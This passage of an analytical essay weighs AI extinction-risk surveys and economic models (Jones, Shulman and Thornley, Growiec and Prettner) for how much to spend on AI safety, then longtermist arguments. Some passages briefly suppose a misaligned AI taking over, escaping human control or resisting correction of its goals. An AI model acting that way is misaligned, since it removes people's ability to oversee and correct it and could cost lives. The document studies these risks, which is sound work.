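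Selection can raise the estimates further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question also specified that AI development would be unimpeded, which probably raised the answers too, and it was asked more than two years later.

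The most widely quoted estimates come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

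Williams's 70% estimate is conditional, so his overall estimate could be much lower. For example, if he thought there was an 80% chance of regulation that removed the danger, his overall estimate would be 20% × 70%, or 14%. The 80% is hypothetical, but without his own figure we can't tell whether he is more worried than Irving.

Several alarming estimates from safety researchers also carry less weight than the same number of estimates from people who had never met, because the researchers read the same arguments and may share the same mistakes. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world in which two of the most prominent figures are married to each other. Agreement from AI models isn't independent confirmation either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 AI models to the AI Impacts question, but the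 models learned from human writing, which includes coverage of these surveys.

### What the answers mean

The AI Impacts question combines extinction and disempowerment, which makes it hard to calculate expected loss from the answers. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%, but one means that AI will kill everyone and the other means that people will live comfortably without power. For a funder who counts only deaths, the first answer implies 820 million expected deaths and the second might imply none. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in *FAQ*, her reply to critics, that the results don't separate the two outcomes. She adds that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. None of the surveys discussed here gives a separate probability for disempowerment, or for an outcome worse than extinction.

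Small changes in wording also produce inconsistent answers. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, one group of researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although an outcome with one specific cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Respondents asked about lost control may think of a scenario that the general question doesn't prompt them to consider. This makes the survey harder to use for estimating the risk from misalignment, because the question about control is the closest to it.

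Forecast dates show a similar effect. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to imagine machines outperforming people at all tasks but being unable to do all jobs for another 56 years.

The format of the answer may matter even more. Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated this result. She also doubts that it explains the answers in her own survey, because a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally write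 0% or 1% than 5%, and the many answers of 10% or more are even harder to explain this way. Her argument is a good reason to think that the researchers who wrote 5% meant roughly that, but it doesn't show that they would give similar estimates if asked in a different way.

### Who answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who already see AI as an existential threat, and that most respondents were not analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that busy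 senior researchers were less likely to reply. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. Grace gives several reasons to think this did not inflate the results:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.
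- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction.
- Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates when they did, so a more representative sample might have looked more worried.

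The third reason is the most convincing, because people with little interest in the subject had little motive to use the survey to raise an alarm. It rules out committed activists as the source of the 5%. We still don't know what the 85% who never answered would have said, and some of them may have stayed away for Dietterich's reasons. About 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any. The bias could also run the other way for the people closest to the technology, because AI Impacts believes its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

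### Whether anyone can forecast this

Better sampling would show more accurately what researchers believe, but their beliefs could still be wrong. Weather forecasters learn by checking their forecasts against thousands of days of weather. No forecaster has that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, and waiting won't provide it. If none happens by 2100, that outcome will be consistent with forecasts of 2%, 10% and even 40%, since all of them put the chance of a catastrophe below half. The forecasts that Todd scored are about what AI can do, and skill at predicting capabilities may not carry over to predicting deaths. The panel's forecast of an event with 50 deaths will be easier to check, but it covers only a single event.

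According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two longtime critics of environmental doom-saying reject putting a single number on doom. They would rather examine each route to disaster and the assumptions behind it. They think attention to extinction has crowded out more plausible catastrophes, especially those that people could cause with AI, and note that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. This is a good argument for separate forecasts at each level of harm, and the routes that the Institute's panel described for smaller disasters are a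 start. But funders still need probabilities, because choosing between protecting power grids and studying misalignment requires judging which disaster is more likely. Refusing to write the number down hides that judgement. Grace similarly says that policy always rests on guesses about the future.

Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he should be. Such uncertainty is a reason to fund research into the size of the risk.

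A low forecast is also poor evidence that safety work is unnecessary, because forecasters take into account what they expect people to do about the danger. A commenter on Hanania's essay suggests that some optimists may expect governments to restrict the technology. Experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose forecasters put the risk at 10% because they expect safety research to reduce it from 20%. A funder who cancelled the research because the forecast was low would raise the risk back to 20%.

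## How much to spend if only people alive today count

Economists have applied to AI the methods governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from car crashes, pollution and disease. Several conclude that rich countries should spend far more on AI safety, even if they count only people alive today. Their calculations use a price for each death avoided, a probability of disaster, and an estimate of how much spending can lower that probability.

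### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Platypus Economics, the newsletter that gives this example, compares that value with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life.

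Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or they can observe what people spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

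The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this to AI in a draft from March 2025. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

**1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person**

American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a year's output. If the danger is 20 years away, each person could pay $5,000 a year until then, or about 6% of GDP per person. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion.

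The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk for certain. Real programmes remove only part of a risk, and each extra dollar usually removes less than the one before. Jones built a model to find where spending should stop.

Charles Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Platypus Economics notes that he wrote this work before the move.

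### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person has an income *y* for a period of *T* years and divides it between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, which means anything that lowers the risk from AI. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, *V* is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β reduces *V* because it comes later. The formula does not include later generations.

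The person should keep spending until one more dollar of mitigation does as much good as a dollar of consumption:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction that the person loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Jones rearranges this condition to separate the quantities people argue about. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation,

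***s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured as a multiple of yearly consumption, and it is the only term that severity affects. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million is a multiple of about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

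For a fuller answer, Jones has to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes

**δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)**

The first part is risk that no amount of money can remove. The second part shrinks towards zero as spending grows, and α determines how fast. He calculates α from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, using α = −*T* × ln(1 − ξ).

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
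|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| *T* | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| *V* | Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

The baseline assumes that research reduces risk only modestly. Spending an entire year's GDP on it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's August 2025 slides. Jones also assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, which makes very large budgets less worthwhile.

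### The results

At the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. A mismatch of units, explained below, probably makes this and the model's other percentages too high. They still show how each parameter affects the result, because Jones changed the parameters one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
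|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
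| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Halving the value of the lives at stake has the same effect on the budget as halving the probability of losing them, because the condition depends only on the product of the two. A 1% chance that everyone dies, a 2% chance that half of humanity dies and a 10% chance that a tenth dies all expose each person to a 1% risk of death. The model gives the same budget for all three, as long as survivors lose nothing.

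The probability in the model therefore has to be the probability of dying. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive, so someone who accepts his estimate and puts the chance of a takeover at 1% should use the row for a 0.5% risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (November 2025) makes the related criticism that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, and do not ask what incentives it would have to help or harm them.

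The best budget for safety research can rise or fall as spending becomes more effective. People are better off consuming the money if it would barely reduce the risk, but if spending is very effective, a smaller sum removes most of the risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each parameter at random with every value in its range equally likely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the draws, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and somewhere in between in the remaining 1.8%. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of draws with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

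The 8.1% is an average across cases with very different best budgets. A funder has to choose one budget without knowing which case is real, and the budget with the best expected result might not be 8.1%. The 33.1% share of cases where the best budget is zero also depends on Jones's ranges, so it is not the probability that safety research is a waste of money.

The August slides repeat the 8.1% and 33.1% figures. The abstract of Jones's published chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes neither, but it keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

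### When the best budget is zero

People should spend nothing if even the first dollar of mitigation does less good than consuming it. The slope of the risk function at zero spending is −αφδ₀, so the best budget is zero when

**α × φ × δ₀ × (β*V* / *u*′(*y*)) < 1**

The last term is the value of life in units of consumption. Jones starts from 180 years of consumption for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. After ten years only 30 remain, which reduces the value to 135, and discounting at 1% a year brings it to about 122. At the baseline, α is 6.93 and φδ₀ is 0.5%, so the product is

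6.93 × 0.005 × 122 = 4.23

The value of life could therefore fall to 1/4.23 of its baseline, or about 24% ($2.4 million per life), before the budget reached zero. Jones uses a simpler approximation for α and gets 3 instead of 4.23, which would put the limit at a third of the baseline.

The budget falls steeply near the limit. The model gives a budget of about 0.6% of GDP at $2.5 million per life, compared with 8.3% at $5 million. Assuming that a disaster would kill half of humanity rather than everyone can therefore halve the budget in one case and almost eliminate it in another.

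### Counting ten years of costs

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own first estimate. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk. At $10 million a life, removing 0.5 percentage points is worth $50,000 per person, or about 5.9% of GDP a year for ten years, so spending more than that isn't worthwhile. Yet the model spends 15.8% a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, and removes only two-thirds of the 0.5 points, a benefit of about $33,000 per person.

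The cause seems to be that the draft mixes two units of time. In the formula for α, one unit of income is GDP over the whole ten years, but the value of life is a multiple of a single year's consumption. The calculation therefore credits mitigation with ten years of funding but counts only one year of its cost. With both in ten-year units, the value of life is 18 instead of 180, and the product in the zero-spending condition drops from 4.23 to 0.42. Because this is below 1, the best baseline budget is zero.

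The next table shows the best budget at $10 million a life, first as the draft calculates it and then with all ten years of cost included. Everything else stays at Jones's baseline.

| Each person's risk of death over the decade | Best spending per year, as in the draft | Best spending per year, counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.6% of GDP | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
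| 2.5% | 25.5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk of death is above about 2.4%. Jones chose 1% as a conservative figure, but AI researchers' median answer in 2023 was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. If that were entirely a risk of dying within ten years, the best budget would be 8.3% of GDP. If the same catastrophe killed only half of humanity, each person's risk would be 2.5% and the best budget 0.6% of GDP. On these assumptions, a funder can't treat extinction and the loss of half of humanity as roughly the same problem.

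The correction also shrinks Jones's back-of-the-envelope estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% for a risk ten years away, which is still about $56 billion a year. This estimate survives the correction, while the baseline budget does not, because it assumes only that a 1% rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01%. It doesn't depend on how much the first dollars reduce the risk compared with later ones.

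### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether the benefits would exceed the cost if the US government funded a list of programmes to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the 10% of the population used in the forecasting studies.

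Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next century include 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

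They then estimate the value of the programmes:

1. The whole package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
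4. The benefit arrives after ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate that the government uses, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit is $517 billion. So the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only people alive today count. Shulman and Thornley find it more reasonable to assume a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The benefits are then over 20 times the costs.

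In the cautious version, the $646 billion benefit would fall to the package's $400 billion cost if catastrophes killed 34% of people instead of five-ninths. In the more favourable version, the death toll could drop to about 3% before the benefit only matched the cost. Another common method, which values each year of healthy life, also brings the benefit closer to the cost. At $100,000 for each year, the benefit is $412 billion. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, it would be about $206 billion, less than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley argue that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s.

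Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a very small share of this package, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The AI spending should therefore be assessed separately. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the spending would need to lower the chance by about 1 in 12,000.

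On Jones's curve, $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 900,000. The whole $400 billion would lower it by about 0.0045 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar lowers risk roughly 22 times as much. Their package covers three dangers and Jones's curve covers one, which may explain some of the gap. Jones also needed the curve to cover budgets of trillions of dollars, and it may understate what the first few billion would achieve. Either way, the gap is much larger than the factor of two between a takeover that kills everyone and one that kills half.

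The test also leaves out benefits that would strengthen the case. The same programmes would prevent some smaller disasters and protect people in other countries. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a programme that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut would fail the test for the United States alone but could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Paying to remove the risk entirely

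The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much higher figures. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow AI through a tree of possibilities. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives with probability *p*₁. It takes over decision-making with probability *p*₂, and it is misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. If it starts out aligned, there is still a probability *p*₄ that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The total probability of doom is

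***p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄**

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are each 50%, *p*₃ is 20% and *p*₄ is 10%. Initial misalignment then contributes 5% and later failure 2%. In one of the later failures they describe, an AI pursues too narrow a version of what people need. If its goal leaves out breathable air, people are safe until the AI finds a way to produce everything else without it.

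Growiec and Prettner calculate that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction from AI. They assume that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, that people discount the future at 3% a year, and that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

Under those assumptions their formula simplifies to

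**share given up = 1 − *e*^(−*p* × *S*)**

where *p* is the probability of extinction and *S* measures what extinction would destroy. Their results imply that *S* is about 20.8. Roughly 10 of that comes from the growth that AI would have brought, and the rest comes from the life people already have. Without the growth, the share for a 10% risk would be about 66%. Halving *S* lowers it from 87.5% to about 65%. With a 1% risk and the full *S*, it is about 19%.

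Severity matters less here than in Jones's model because people are already close to giving up everything. If satisfaction from extra consumption fades faster, as most evidence suggests, people would go further, either giving up almost all consumption to avoid extinction or preferring not to build the technology at all.

These figures are the most that people would pay for a guarantee of safety. They are not budgets, because nobody can offer that guarantee, and Growiec and Prettner do not model how much risk a given sum would remove. They also count more than the people alive today, adding up satisfaction over an unlimited future, although at their discount rate a benefit a century away counts only about 5% as much as the same benefit now.

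*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater risk gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. A person's own risk of dying has a weaker effect, since their children may still be alive to benefit.

In Jones's model, a greater risk from AI raises the budget. The two results are compatible if they concern different risks. Safety research is worth more when the danger it can remove is greater, but less when other dangers are greater, because someone who expects a nuclear war to kill everyone soon afterwards gains little by surviving AI. Growiec and Prettner offer the paradox mainly to explain why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes.

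### Can small risks put a price on everyone's death?

Researchers usually measure the value of a statistical life from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies that value to a risk a hundred times as large. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying might not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, because many of them do not have that much.

Jones's model partly accounts for this objection, since giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it. Without that feature, his baseline would be 20.8% of GDP instead of 15.8%. The objection is weaker still for a limited programme, where what matters is how much the programme lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is within the range of ordinary safety decisions.

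Human extinction may also differ from the same number of separate deaths, a possibility that Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. People might pay more to prevent extinction because it would also kill their children and friends and destroy everything they hoped to leave behind. Growiec and Prettner cite a theoretical argument that evolution should make people more averse to risks that everyone shares than to equal risks they face separately. On the other hand, parents pay for safer cars partly to avoid leaving their children orphaned, and that reason doesn't apply to extinction. Wage studies can't show which effect is larger, because no job carries a risk of killing everyone.

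Lashkari also points to catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of economic and political power. If people lost control but still lived comfortably, a calculation based on the value of life would put their loss at zero. A government that used only this method would spend nothing to prevent that outcome, although its citizens might pay a good deal to keep their freedom. Researchers could ask people how much they would pay, as they do for risks of death, but none of these calculations includes such a figure.

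### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins by comparing the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to spend. The 0.3% is also the share of people who died despite the response, not the risk that the response removed. If the response prevented as many deaths as occurred, it cost about $1.1 million per life saved, far below the $10 million his model uses as the value of a life. If a life were valued at only $1.1 million, even the draft's own calculation would give a budget of zero.

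People may have been willing to pay more than they did, so the low figure does not prove that they value their lives so little. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. But that estimate also relies on the value of a statistical life, so it isn't an independent check on the AI model.

Lashkari adds that Covid had a clear link to individual deaths and that people knew what they were giving up to avoid it, whereas the benefits of spending on AI risk are less clear. He also suggests comparing AI risk with climate change. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, though its trends are more predictable than those of AI and the possible disasters more concrete.

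### An effectiveness that nobody has measured

Jones had no data on how much of the risk spending can remove, or how quickly. He allowed for almost every possibility, from spending being useless to its working almost perfectly. This reflects his uncertainty fairly, but it makes his result depend on how he weighted the possibilities. Existing budgets are too small to help much. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. One per cent of American GDP is more than 6,000 times as much, and nobody has observed what research on that scale would achieve.

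Spending on safety is also difficult to separate from decisions about AI itself. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI. If a proposal slows the release of AI, people wait longer for its benefits. Jones's model leaves out this loss because it takes income as given, though Jones modeled the trade-off between growth and risk separately in 2024.

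Lashkari adds two complications. Jones treats the probability of disaster as known, but people often dislike not knowing the odds. A cautious government might plan for the worst probability it finds plausible, which would usually mean spending more. People will also learn about the danger as AI develops, which can favour waiting to commit large sums, unless the research takes so long that it has to start before the evidence arrives.

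Without a measurement of how effective safety research is, we can still ask how much a given budget would have to achieve. In his August slides, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American. At $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 1 in 33,000. On his baseline curve, it would lower the risk by about 1 in 90,000. To justify the $100 billion, research would have to be nearly three times as effective as the baseline assumes, or the risk of death would have to be nearly 3% instead of 1%.

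## How future generations change the calculation

Most of the budgets above depend only on people alive today. If future people count as well, extinction could be far worse than 8.2 billion deaths, because it would also prevent every later life. Several philosophers have concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than almost anything else people could do. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous later centuries will be. Other critics object to basing a budget on tiny probabilities of enormous value.

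### The argument from the size of the future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Today, the surviving 1% would be 82 million people. They could rebuild, and humanity might continue for hundreds of millions of years.

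*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives the future could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain 10 billion biological humans, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If minds can run on computers, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. Even on the lower estimate, each second of delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

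Bostrom nevertheless argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is ten million years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Later writers often use his title, "Astronomical Waste", for the loss that extinction would cause. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* suggests keeping that phrase for the loss from delay and calling the larger loss "astronomical stakes".

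Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes the case without assuming space travel. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future would contain about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, expected lives. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

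Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more demanding version. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they define as starting about 100 years from now. They also claim that every such option does much more good after that point than before it.

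They compare ways to spend $100. Nets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, they consider 10²⁴ a reasonable minimum for the expected number of future lives. They also estimate that spending $250 billion on preventing pandemics would cut the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 2.2 million. On those figures, $100 spent on preventing pandemics would save about 200 million expected lives.

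The whole argument depends on seven premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Their lives would be good on the whole.
3. Creating a good life has value, so it is a loss if that life never begins.
4. Value adds up across people, and a life counts as much in a million years as it does today.
5. People can lower the risk of extinction now, and humanity would then have a real chance of lasting a very long time.
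6. If humanity died out, nothing of similar value would take its place.
7. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value, even if most of that value comes from unlikely outcomes.

### Does creating good lives have value?

People with person-affecting views reject the third premise. They think it is good to make people happier but not to create more happy people, because someone who never exists misses nothing. This fits many everyday judgements. For example, few people think a couple does something bad by choosing not to have a child who would have been happy.

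However, the view is hard to state consistently. The philosopher John Broome imagines a couple who could have no child, a child with a decent life, or the same child with an excellent life. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, having no child is exactly as good as either alternative. The decent life and the excellent life would then be equally good, although the child would plainly be better off with the excellent one. But those who say instead that every good life adds value have to accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than billions of people with wonderful lives.

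Greaves and MacAskill think strong longtermism can survive without the third premise. Thornley explains that the design of a superintelligent AI could affect how well future people live as well as whether they exist, and that preventing vast numbers of bad lives matters on any plausible view. This reply is weaker against the strictest person-affecting views. Bostrom notes that actions with a large effect on the future typically also change which people are born, so they may not make any particular future person better off. A funder who accepts such a view has little reason to go beyond the calculations for people alive today.

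### Thorstad's counter-result

Thorstad's objection does not depend on population ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, he grants that good lives add value and that people should maximise expected value, and then questions whether humanity would last long enough for the argument to work. He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*. The risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and extinction leaves nothing of value. Humanity gains a century's value only by surviving that century, so the expected value of the future is

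*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

With a 10% risk per century, this comes to 9*v*.

Now suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets *v* for this century and can expect *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* from later ones, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

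***f* × *r* × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v***

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk per century, *r*, is. If *r* is 10%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. Survival is worth 10*v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If *r* is 1%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.1 percentage points, but survival is worth 100*v*, so the gain is still 0.1*v*. The gain stays the same because when the risk is higher, safety work can remove more of it, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Even reducing this century's risk to zero would gain only *v*.

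In this model, a higher risk doesn't make safety work more valuable, although people who think the risk is very high often believe it does. If we measure progress in percentage points, a higher risk makes the work less valuable. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% per century and 1*v* when it is 1%.

Future generations still matter considerably. If each century contains 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 10% per century, surviving this century is worth about 100 billion lives, or 12 times the number of people alive today. With 10²⁴ expected lives, it would be worth about 120 trillion times today's population. The choice between these estimates can reverse a funding decision. With 100 billion lives at stake instead of 10²⁴, $100 spent on the pandemic programme saves only about 0.00002 expected lives by preventing extinction, while the same amount spent on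 the malaria nets saves about 1,400 times as many.

The model may be too pessimistic because later centuries could be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the value of a century grows over time. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one if growth is linear, 100 times if it is quadratic, and 1,000 times if it is cubic.

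| How the value of a century changes | Gain at 20% risk per century | Gain at 2% | Gain at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Grows linearly | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Grows by the square | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Grows by the cube | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | About 75 million *v* |

The value of each century might grow with the cube of time if a civilisation settled planets in every direction at a fixed speed. Such growth makes safety work far more valuable, but mostly where the risk is already low. Exponential growth could overturn the result. With a 10% risk per century, the expected value of the future is infinite if the value of a century grows by more than about 11% per century (0.1% a year) forever. Over a million years, that growth would multiply the value of a century by more than 10⁴⁵⁰, which no known source of energy or matter could support.

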